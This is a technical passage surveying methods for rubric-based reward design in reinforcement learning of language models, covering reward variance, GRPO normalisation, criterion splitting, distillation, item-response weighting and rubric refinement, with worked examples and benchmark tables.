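Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance can slow learning even when the reward is perfectly accurate. By accuracy they mean how often the reward puts two responses in the right order, whatever the gap between them. Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are for responses that the policy is likely to write. Their main result is a lower limit on training time:

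minimum time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases by a factor of 10. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. When variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly, so the policy barely changes for a long time.

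The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response, in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be far slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This second proof covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

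Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in ordinary language models. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with different rewards and treated the scores of one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. Five of the rewards came from ordinary reward models that ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Another kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was only 0.11. True quality rose much more slowly with this reward than with less accurate ones. In longer runs, however, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and could eventually make the policy worse.

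For best-of-N selection, where only the ranking matters, the perfectly accurate reward would always be the best choice.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the size of the advantages, but it also magnifies errors, as in the earlier example of near-ties. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the same noise, halving the reward variance at least doubles a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update. Razin and colleagues likewise found in preliminary tests that multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends.

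Whether to keep the division seems to depend on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without it when the rewards came from a noisy reward model, but little difference when the rewards had no noise. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that the division can speed up training under mild conditions, although the options were statistically indistinguishable in their tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither keeping nor removing the division can separate responses that the judge scored the same.

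### What each kind of criterion lacks

No response passes an unreachable criterion, so training has none to reinforce. Many responses pass a saturated criterion, but its pass mark is too low to distinguish the better ones. *RuACT* tested this difference on the untrained Qwen3-4B.

For 100 unreachable cases, adding the criterion to the policy's prompt raised the share of responses that passed from 1.13% to 91.25%. Generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%, though they weren't matched for length. The paper concludes that the policy can meet these criteria but rarely does so unprompted.

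That may be too generous, because some criteria contain the answer. One medical prompt in the paper asks how a patient's disease is inherited, and a criterion requires the response to identify the pattern as X-linked recessive. None of the untrained policy's eight responses identifies it. With the criterion in the prompt, the policy can pass by copying the answer, even if it couldn't have worked it out. Some of the rise could also come from responses that the judge passes wrongly, since a visible criterion gives the policy wording to match.

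For saturated criteria, a separate judge scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it met the criterion, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The scores differed within the group in 71% of saturated cases, compared with 29% of unreachable ones. Any difference counted, however small, so random variation in the judge's scores may explain part of the 71%.

### Teaching an unreachable criterion

RuACT's remedy for unreachable criteria is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's predictions. Here the other model is a copy of the policy that can see the criteria:

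1. The policy writes eight ordinary responses. The system selects up to three criteria that they all fail, starting with the highest weights.
2. The system adds these criteria to the prompt, and a frozen copy of the policy writes one guided response.
3. The judge scores the guided response on the whole rubric. Distillation goes ahead only if it beats all eight ordinary responses.
4. The system takes the best ordinary response. At each position in it, the copy and the policy both predict the next token from the same preceding text, but only the copy sees the added criteria.
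5. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the copy's, while GRPO continues as usual.

The distillation loss at each position is

loss = sum over possible next tokens of q × log(q / p)

where q is the probability from the copy that sees the criteria and p is the policy's own. The loss is zero where the two agree. In the fever example, the copy would see "advises giving fluids" and read along in Response 1. Where that response moves on to home care, the copy might give a high probability to a sentence about drinks. The policy would learn to do the same without seeing the criterion. It never imitates the guided response itself, which only determines whether distillation goes ahead.

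Step 3 tests guided responses because they may meet the added criteria but neglect others. Only 45% passed. Removing the test from a version that used only this remedy barely changed the score on the medical prompts (55.15 to 55.18) but lowered the HealthBench score from 38.57 to 37.45.

To test whether the policy retained what it learned, they tracked 931 criteria that had been unreachable for the untrained policy. A criterion counted as recovered if at least one of eight responses passed it without added guidance. After 200 steps, ordinary GRPO had recovered 35.02%, distillation alone 38.78%, and the full method 42.86%. GRPO's figure is high for criteria that began with no signal, probably because the policy applies what it learns from other criteria and prompts. Distillation alone recovered less than four points more than GRPO. Including the remedy for saturated criteria added about another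 four points, but the reason is unclear. The full method produced longer responses, which have more chances to meet a criterion, and each method had only one training run.

*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had already used a similar teacher for unreachable criteria, without the test in step 3. Its teacher received all the missed criteria at once and recovered about 43% to 64% of them, compared with RuACT's 91% for one criterion at a time. Compared with GRPO, distilling from this teacher reduced the share of prompts with an unreachable criterion by 2.8 percentage points in medicine and 5.5 in science.

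Such a teacher may also stop helping partway through training. Zheng and colleagues distilled from a frozen copy of the initial policy that saw the full rubric. In medical training with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the lead over GRPO reached 2.9 points by step 110 and then stopped growing. At step 200, they split the run into branches. Nearly 200 steps later, the branch without the teacher had gained 5.06 points, while the branch that kept it at full strength had gained 2.88. The teacher could still score 90.5 when it wrote with the rubric in view, so the policy still had more to learn from it, but matching its predictions had become a poor way to do so. RuACT's runs ended at step 200, so they don't show whether its teacher should also be removed at some point.

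### Splitting a saturated criterion

For a saturated criterion, RuACT looks for narrower questions that the responses answer differently:

1. The system selects up to three saturated criteria. For each, a separate model proposes up to five narrower criteria, called children, from the prompt and the original criterion (the parent), without seeing the responses.
2. The judge checks every child against the eight responses.
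3. The system keeps only children that some responses pass and others fail, with at most three per prompt. If too few qualify, the model gets one more attempt, with feedback on the rejected ones.
4. The parent keeps half its weight, and its children share the other half equally.

A parent and its children together contribute

(parent's weight / sum of positive weights) × (½ × parent's verdict + ½ × share of children passed)

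where the parent's verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose that, later in training, all four responses to the parent pass A, B and D but still leave out fluids. Every reward is 0.9 and every advantage is zero. The system splits A, "states when to seek emergency care", into "names specific warning signs" and "puts the emergency advice before home care".

| Response | Children passed | Contribution of A | Reward | Advantage |
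| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Both | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.41 |
| 2 | Warning signs only | 0.375 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 3 | Order only | 0.375 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 4 | Neither | 0.25 | 0.65 | −1.41 |

Response 1 now earns a higher reward, and emergency care still counts for at most half of the total. But limiting the weight doesn't limit the advantage, so one wrong verdict on a child criterion can still dominate the update in an otherwise tied group.

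Finding useful child criteria takes a lot of judging. Of 93,523 candidates, 64% got the same verdict on all eight responses, which makes them as inactive as their parent criteria, and the system kept only 21%. The share that every response passed rose from 43% to 54% during training, so useful distinctions became harder to find as the policy improved.

To test whether the new distinctions reflect quality, the experimenters had an independent judge rate 2,400 new responses to 300 prompts and compared its ranking with the rewards. A tie in the rewards counted as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

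| Reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original criteria | 65.92% | 57.74% |
| With children | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With shuffled children | 90.44% | 53.62% |

The child criteria separated many more pairs, but agreement rose by only three points. These figures imply that, both before and after splitting, the rewards ranked about 62% of the pairs they separated in the same order as the judge. This estimate is approximate because the agreement figures leave out pairs the judge rated equal. Splitting therefore produced more distinctions of about the same accuracy. The shuffled child criteria separated even more pairs but lowered agreement, so a developer can't judge a split by how many ties it breaks. The quality ratings come from a language model rather than from doctors, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

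### Benchmark results

The main comparison for Qwen3-4B used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the evaluation judge. RuscaRL, another method in the table, shows rubric criteria to the policy while the policy writes its training responses.

| Method | Medical prompts | HealthBench | Science prompts | ResearchQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 50.38 | 35.45 | 66.16 | 59.16 | 52.79 |
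| GRPO | 53.55 | 37.62 | 70.08 | 64.82 | 56.52 |
| Reweighting | 55.34 | 38.46 | 70.28 | 65.02 | 57.28 |
| RuscaRL | 55.36 | 37.10 | 69.38 | 65.33 | 56.79 |
| Distillation only | 55.15 | 38.57 | 70.53 | 66.12 | 57.59 |
| Splitting only | 55.50 | 38.77 | 70.47 | 64.62 | 57.34 |
| Full RuACT | 56.34 | 40.12 | 70.59 | 69.44 | 59.12 |

RuACT's average is 2.6 points above GRPO's. The gain is largest on ResearchQA, at 4.6 points, but is only half a point on the science prompts. Each remedy alone does about as well as reweighting, so most of RuACT's advantage over reweighting comes from combining them. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average rose from 45.04 with GRPO to 47.17 with RuACT. With Qwen3.7-Max as the judge, the average gains were similar, but the 4B policy's gain on the science prompts disappeared.

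A simpler method, which discards groups with tied total rewards and samples more prompts to replace them, scored nearly as well as RuACT in medicine. It averaged 47.78 on the two medical tests, compared with 48.23 for RuACT and 45.59 for GRPO. RuACT and GRPO ran for the same number of training steps, but RuACT used more computation because it required extra responses and judge calls.

Both policies are small, and a larger one would probably have fewer unreachable criteria and more saturated ones. The four benchmarks also score responses against rubrics, so they could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges compared responses without a rubric. RuACT's answers were longer than GRPO's, and the RuACT paper includes no such comparison. The paper compares the medical policy only with the untrained model on MT-Bench, where the first-turn score rose from 8.31 to 8.64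 out of 10.

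## How verdict format and aggregation change the reward

Two developers using the same criteria and the same judge can get different rewards if one asks for a pass or fail on each criterion and the other asks for a rating from 0 to 10, or if they combine the answers with different formulas. These choices are easier to change than a rubric, and they affect how many responses tie and which response ranks first.

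### Two measures of ties

Zhang and colleagues use two measures of how well a reward separates the responses in a group:

- **Response-level tie rate** is the tie rate described earlier, calculated from each group's rewards and averaged over all groups.
- **Group-level uniformity rate** is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

Suppose six of eight responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six at 0.8 form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The rewards are not all equal, so the group doesn't count toward the uniformity rate. The advantages are 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the response at 0.6 and −2.56 for the one at 0. Training on this group mostly steers the policy away from the worst response and can't favour any of the top six over the other five.

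Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary pass/fail verdicts produced tie rates of 26% to 38% early in training, but only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform.

### Ratings, critiques and batches

Zhang and colleagues started from the common set-up described earlier, in which the judge checks one criterion per call and writes a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. They changed one part at a time and used each version to train new policies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B as judges. They trained each policy on either the medical or the science prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, then gave it two tests in the same field, for eight comparisons per judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the tests.

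The table shows the average change in test score, in points out of 100, and how many of the eight scores improved.

| Change from the common set-up | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | +0.4 (3 of 8) | +1.1 (7 of 8) |
| Critique after the verdict | +1.8 (8 of 8) | +0.1 (4 of 8) |
| No critique | +0.8 (4 of 8) | −0.2 (4 of 8) |
| All criteria in one call | −1.2 (3 of 8) | −0.4 (3 of 8) |

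Repeated runs of the same set-up often differed by half a point or more, so the smallest changes may be chance.

Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and the uniformity rate in seven. They also produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing. A finer scale seems to help mainly when the judge is good enough to use it.

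Putting the critique after the verdict helped only the small judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it. This could explain why the small judge does badly when the critique comes first, but not why it does better with a critique after the verdict than with no critique at all. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can't influence a verdict that comes before it. That improvement must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

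Judging all the criteria in one call saves a lot of computation, taking 8 calls instead of 80 for ten criteria and eight responses. But it raised the tie rate in seven of eight combinations and lowered the judge's accuracy in seven. The small judge also passed more criteria, especially those early in the list or in the middle. In science, its tie rate rose from 33% to 57% with one policy and from 26% to 64% with the other. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Tyagi and colleagues tried making one call per category of criteria but dropped it because the judge tended to merge or skip criteria.

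### Why a less accurate judge can train a better policy

Zhang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models, and the more accurate verdict format usually did not train the better policy. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than pass/fail verdicts in all four combinations of policy and field, yet training on ratings usually produced the better policy. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four combinations, but training on them improved only three of eight test scores.

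Part of the explanation may be how they define accuracy. A pass/fail verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses a tenth of a point of accuracy for each point it differs from the stronger models' average. Suppose four responses differ in how clearly they say when to seek emergency care:

| Response | Stronger models' rating | Pass/fail verdict | Severe judge's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
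| 1 | 10 | Pass | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | Pass | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | Pass | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Fail | 0 |

If the first three responses should pass, the pass/fail judge is 100% accurate, while the severe judge is only 70% accurate because every rating is three points too low. But if this were the only criterion, the severe judge's advantages would be exactly right (1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57), because GRPO cancels an error shared by every rating. The pass/fail judge would give the first three responses the same advantage of 0.58 even though they differ in quality, and its accuracy doesn't reflect that loss.

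Tyagi and colleagues removed the one-sentence explanation that a small judge, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote before each verdict. Its agreement with a stronger judge stayed at 91.4%, but its pass rates ranked the models it was judging in a different order.

Fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses without writing critiques, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups were uniform over the first 80 training steps. When it wrote critiques first, the figures were 35% and 6%. Yet the two policies finished within 0.2 points of each other on both medical tests. The tie rates come from a single run, and the judge may have separated responses better later in training. Still, if ties were the main limit on these policies, doubling the tie rate should have noticeably lowered the test scores.

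The safest way to choose a format is therefore to train a small policy with each one and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues scored the policies with rubrics, so their results show only which format raises rubric scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores can rise while responses get worse.

### How far results from small policies carry

Policies of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters are small by current standards and make many basic mistakes, so even a crude verdict can often tell their responses apart. A stronger policy's responses would pass more of the same criteria, which should make ratings more useful.

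Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Ratings did better on three of four tests, critique-last did better than critique-first on three, and batching did better on two and worse on two. The comparisons use each run's highest score at any checkpoint, which makes small differences even less reliable.

The size of the judge probably matters more than the size of the policy. Critique order and batching had much smaller effects with GPT-OSS-20B than with Qwen2.5-3B, so a developer with a strong judge may see little benefit from moving the critique and little harm from batching. Ratings had a larger effect with GPT-OSS-20B, so that result is the most likely to apply to larger systems.

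### Using the judge without training

The same judge can also improve responses directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 400 medical and science questions with two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, without training them further. The judge was either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In best-of-N selection, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each response one score from 0 to 100. Choosing the best of four responses raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single response, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of revision based on the judge's suggestions raised the score in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

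Beam search was less reliable. The judge scores unfinished responses, and the policy continues only the highest-scoring ones. For Llama on science questions, every version scored between 40.5 and 54.8, below the 55.1 from writing a single response. The judge may be discarding beginnings that would have led to good answers.

These gains are much larger than the differences between judging formats, but the judge selected responses with the same rubrics that the final grader used. New user questions usually come without a rubric, so someone would have to write one before the system could answer.

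### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

The weighted sum gives each passed criterion a fixed number of points, so responses with different strengths can tie. Rubric Response Theory (RRT), proposed by Yazdani and colleagues, instead treats the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. It adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers.

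RRT gives each criterion two parameters. Its difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination parameter, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. For a response of quality z:

chance of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. The reward is the value of z that makes this expression as large as possible:

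sum over passed criteria of log(chance of passing) + sum over failed criteria of log(1 − chance of passing) − z²/2

The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, the average quality, when the verdicts provide little evidence.

Suppose the four criteria for the feverish child have these parameters:

| Criterion | Weight | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: emergency care | 5 | 0 | 1 |
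| B: child's age | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C: fluids | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: plain language | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Three new responses then get the following rewards:

| Response | Criteria passed | Weighted sum | RRT estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | B, C | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Y | B, D | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Z | A | 0.5 | −0.31 |

X and Y tie under the weighted sum because fluids and plain language have the same weight. RRT ranks X higher because the criterion only X passes is harder and more closely tied to quality than the one only Y passes.

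Z shows the drawback of this approach. It is the only response that says when to seek emergency care, so the weighted sum ranks it first. RRT ranks it last because its estimate doesn't use the weights and Z passes only one criterion.

A small network predicts the two parameters from the text of the prompt and criterion. After each training step, the system updates the network using the latest verdicts. With the logistic curve, another common choice, the ranking would depend only on the discrimination parameters of the passed criteria, not on difficulty.

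### What RRT gains and saves

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Although RRT ignores the weights during training, it raised both the average share of criteria met and the average weighted score by 1.7 points over GRPO with the weighted sum. Performance on a few essential criteria could still have declined despite the higher averages.

The gain did not carry over to the other two policies. RRT scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it with Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.7-point gain may be partly due to chance.

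The effect on length was more consistent. In all 12 combinations of policy and prompt set, the policy trained with RRT had a shorter median response than the one trained on the weighted sum. With Qwen3.5-2B, the average of these medians grew by 22% during training with RRT and by 134% with the weighted sum. Rubric training often produces padded answers, so this difference could matter more than a point or two of rubric score, but we would need a rubric-free comparison to confirm that.

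RRT can also reduce the number of judge calls. A verdict is most informative about quality when the response is about equally likely to pass or fail and the criterion has a high discrimination parameter. The system judges the criterion that should be most informative about the current group, updates its quality estimates, and repeats this until it has used its budget. The table shows the average weighted score over the four prompt sets. The network's parameters stayed fixed in these RRT runs, which lowers the score slightly.

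| Reward | Criteria judged | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | All | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | All | 75.2 |
| RRT | Most informative 80% | 74.9 |
| RRT | Most informative half | 73.9 |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2 |

Judging half of the criteria cut judge calls by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science prompts from RubricHub. It also lost nearly all of RRT's gain. Judging 80% of the criteria kept most of that gain.

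### Does a rubric measure one quality?

RRT assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality and that, once this quality is known, one verdict doesn't help predict another. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by measuring how much information pairs of verdicts share. The estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of this shared information. Most of the clear exceptions were pairs of criteria with similar wording, which RRT may count as separate evidence when they check the same thing.

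However, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria was only 0.04 on the medical prompts and at most 0.12 on the others. A single quality may explain most of that weak correlation and still be a poor predictor of whether a response passes a particular criterion. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted one verdict from a response's other verdicts, they ranked a passing response above a failing one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

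The assumption is most doubtful when criteria conflict. For example, a response may pass a brevity criterion because it omits details that three other criteria require. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that such rubrics may need several quality estimates instead of one.

### Giving more weight to informative criteria

In POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues adjust the human weights during training instead of replacing them. They first measured how often two untrained models passed each criterion on 1,300 prompts. Between 45% and 51% of the weight was on inactive criteria. Human weights were also almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied, so an important criterion was about as likely as a minor one to separate the responses.

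POW3R multiplies each human weight by a factor:

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (spread of this criterion's verdicts / average spread in its category)

The spread is the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is largest when half of the responses pass. POW3R keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5 and changes it gradually from one pass through the training data to the next. It also gives each category of criteria, such as factual accuracy or style, the same total weight.

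Suppose A (weight 5) and B (weight 3) are the only criteria in a category. Of eight responses, one passes A and four pass B. The spreads are 0.33 and 0.5, so the factors are 0.92 and 1.13. Before any smoothing, A's weight falls to 4.6 and B's rises to 3.4.

The table shows scores on difficult HealthBench prompts, averaged over three training runs. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 for a perfect response and 0 for anything else.

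| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 28.0 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| All-or-nothing | 27.8 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
| Weighted sum | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Weighted sum with equal categories | 30.5 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| POW3R | 32.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

The policies learned nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because they so rarely wrote a perfect response that in most groups every response got the same reward. Smaller sets of criteria that must all be met, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, are much easier to satisfy.

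Balancing the categories provided nearly half of POW3R's improvement over the ordinary weighted sum across these three policies and three others that Tyagi and colleagues trained on questions about images. The balancing doesn't depend on the policy's responses, so a developer could get that part of the gain from a fixed formula.

Inactive criteria cancel out, so the rest of the gain must come from changing the relative weights of the criteria that separate the responses.

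*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives separate rewards for different classes of criteria instead of a single total. It reports that these rewards vary more within a response group than the combined score does. Some of the extra variation is arithmetic, because opposite differences between responses cancel when the scores are combined. The extra variation helps only if it reflects real differences in quality.

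### When informative criteria displace important ones

A criterion can separate responses well without being important. For this reason, *MatrixReward* (2026) combines weights based on variation with separate weights for importance, and chooses the balance anew for each response group. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that dropping importance weights and weighting all criteria equally lets several minor criteria together outweigh an essential one.

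POW3R's limits reduce this risk but don't remove it. In the extreme, a weight of 5 can fall to 3.35 while a weight of 3 rises to 4.5, which reverses their order. POW3R can also reduce a criterion's weight just as the policy begins to meet it. When only one response in eight says when to seek emergency care, POW3R shifts weight towards criteria that the policy already meets half the time, even though the emergency advice matters most.

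*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight in the opposite direction in such cases. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P measures how well the current responses, especially the better ones, already meet that criterion. If P were the share of responses that pass, the weight would be 5 × 0.77 = 3.8 for A (emergency care) and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for B (the child's age). A would then count about five times as much as B, although its original weight is less than twice as large.

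This reward raised the average score over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the best fixed rule, for policies of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The gain was about one point on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding each response mainly for its weakest criterion, but this did worse on average than the ordinary weighted sum. POW3R and Focal Reward can move the same weight in opposite directions and both report gains, so neither result shows that its rule finds the ideal weights, and a direct comparison on the same rubrics would help.

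Another problem is that methods that reward variation tend to give more weight to criteria on which the judge guesses at random, because the verdicts on those criteria are very mixed. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by corrupting verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measuring how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts, with 100% being a perfect match. At a moderate level of corruption on medical prompts, the match was 48% for the fixed human weights, 44% for POW3R and 39% for DIVA, which weights criteria by variation alone. A version of RRT with parameters fitted separately to each rubric reached 56%.

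RRT had an advantage only when the errors affected some criteria and not others. When the same share of errors was spread evenly across all criteria, or when the judge was more lenient towards longer responses, RRT did slightly worse than counting passes. Leniency towards longer responses is a realistic error for a language-model judge, and no weighting of the criteria can correct it if it affects all of them.

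## Writing criteria that separate strong responses

When a rubric gives two responses identical verdicts, it needs a new criterion. The rubric writer is more likely to find one by comparing responses than by reading the prompt alone.

### Why criteria written from the prompt are generic

A model given only a parent's question about a fever can list what any good answer contains, such as accurate information, advice to give fluids and a warning about when to see a doctor. But most answers from a capable model meet all these criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is the task rather than the model's ability, because the model describes a good response when the rubric needs to separate two responses of similar quality. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "rubric drift", in which criteria become generic or stop reflecting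 what responses contain.

Suppose the model is now given two strong answers. Both tell the parent to seek help for a high fever, but only one says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs urgent care. The model can use this difference to write a criterion that it might not have written from the question alone.

Comparing two responses could suggest a criterion based on a superficial difference, such as headings that only one of them has. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses and base its criteria on them, so it uses a reward that discourages superficial ones. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead gives its rubric generator the preference label for each pair, then checks whether a judge using the new rubric picks the preferred response.

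### Why errors at the top matter most

In over-optimization, the training reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published at ICLR 2026, argues that this comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses.

Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

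The exponential heavily favours high rewards. If β is 0.1, the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability is 148 times as large for a reward of 1 as for a reward of 0.5. Errors at the top of the ranking therefore matter more than errors at the bottom, because the trained policy will write the top responses often and the bottom ones rarely.

To calculate the damage, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure true quality as a rank from 0 to 1 among the untrained policy's responses. The reward has the same uniform distribution but may put responses in the wrong order. Average quality after training is then

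∫ q(u) × exp(u / β) du / [β × (exp(1 / β) − 1)]

where u is the reward, q(u) is the true quality of responses with that reward, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Reward used in training | Average true quality |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 0.500 |
| Correct order | 0.900 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.898 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.595 |

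The policy's KL divergence from the original model is the same in all three training cases. Reversing the bottom half barely reduces the gain, while reversing the top half removes three quarters of it.

The theorem leaves out two common problems. It assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a judge that also favours length. It also assumes that the reward is uniformly distributed, which rules out the ties this section is about, where many responses share a score. The argument is still a good reason to care about the top of the ranking, but it doesn't show how much a rubric helps by breaking ties there.

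### Refining a rubric on pairs of strong responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. A judge scores a pool of responses from strong models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 sees the two highest-scoring responses and the rubric, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria so that the rubric separates them better.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric.

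In one example, a girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose an infected blood clot behind the eyes and call it an emergency, so both score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds one criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another about other nerves the clot may affect. The responses then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

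The imaging criterion is useful, but the second one is less convincing. The winning response, as printed, mentions only one nerve, so either the printed version is shortened or the judge gave false credit. The instructions in step 3 don't specify which response is better, so GPT-4.1 has to decide which differences are worth rewarding.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different versions of the procedure. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies with Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. PRBench is a set of professional questions with expert rubrics.

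| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

The win rates favour the method somewhat, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model for both to keep disagreements between two models out of the comparison. The benchmark scores, which use experts' rubrics, show smaller but consistent gains of 5.1 points in medicine and 3.3 in finance. In longer runs, policies trained on the prompt-only rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. When the rubrics were refined with four diverse pairs, the decline came much later,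 so refinement delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it.

To test whether the improvement comes from the top of the ranking, as the theory predicts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses, counting ties as errors. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the prompt-only rubric to 49.2% with four great pairs. On pairs from the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. The larger gain on strong responses fits the theory. But four diverse pairs gave slightly lower agreement on those responses (47.9%) and still trained the best policy, so accuracy at the top doesn't fully explain the improvement.

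Rubrics also seem to make better use of outside responses than learned reward models do. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy scored 28.0 on HealthBench, compared with 30.4 when the pairs came from the base policy. They suggest that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. A rubric can include a fact from Gemini's response without rewarding its style.

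### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

*Chasing the Tail* looks for differences between two responses at a time. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, or RRD, starts from criteria that too many responses pass. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe it as follows:

1. A model proposes criteria from the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
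2. A judge checks every criterion against the eight responses. If more than two pass, the model proposes two narrower criteria.
3. A first filter discards criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over responses from GPT-4o. Other checks discard criteria that contradict existing ones or that existing ones already cover by about 70% or more.
4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
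5. The system assigns weights that reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree.

In the fever example, all eight responses might pass the criterion "recommends fluids". The model could then propose "suggests small, frequent drinks" and "describes the signs of dehydration". *RuACT* makes similar splits during training, using the policy's own responses, whereas RRD makes them before training, using responses from stronger models. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

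### The error bound and the weights

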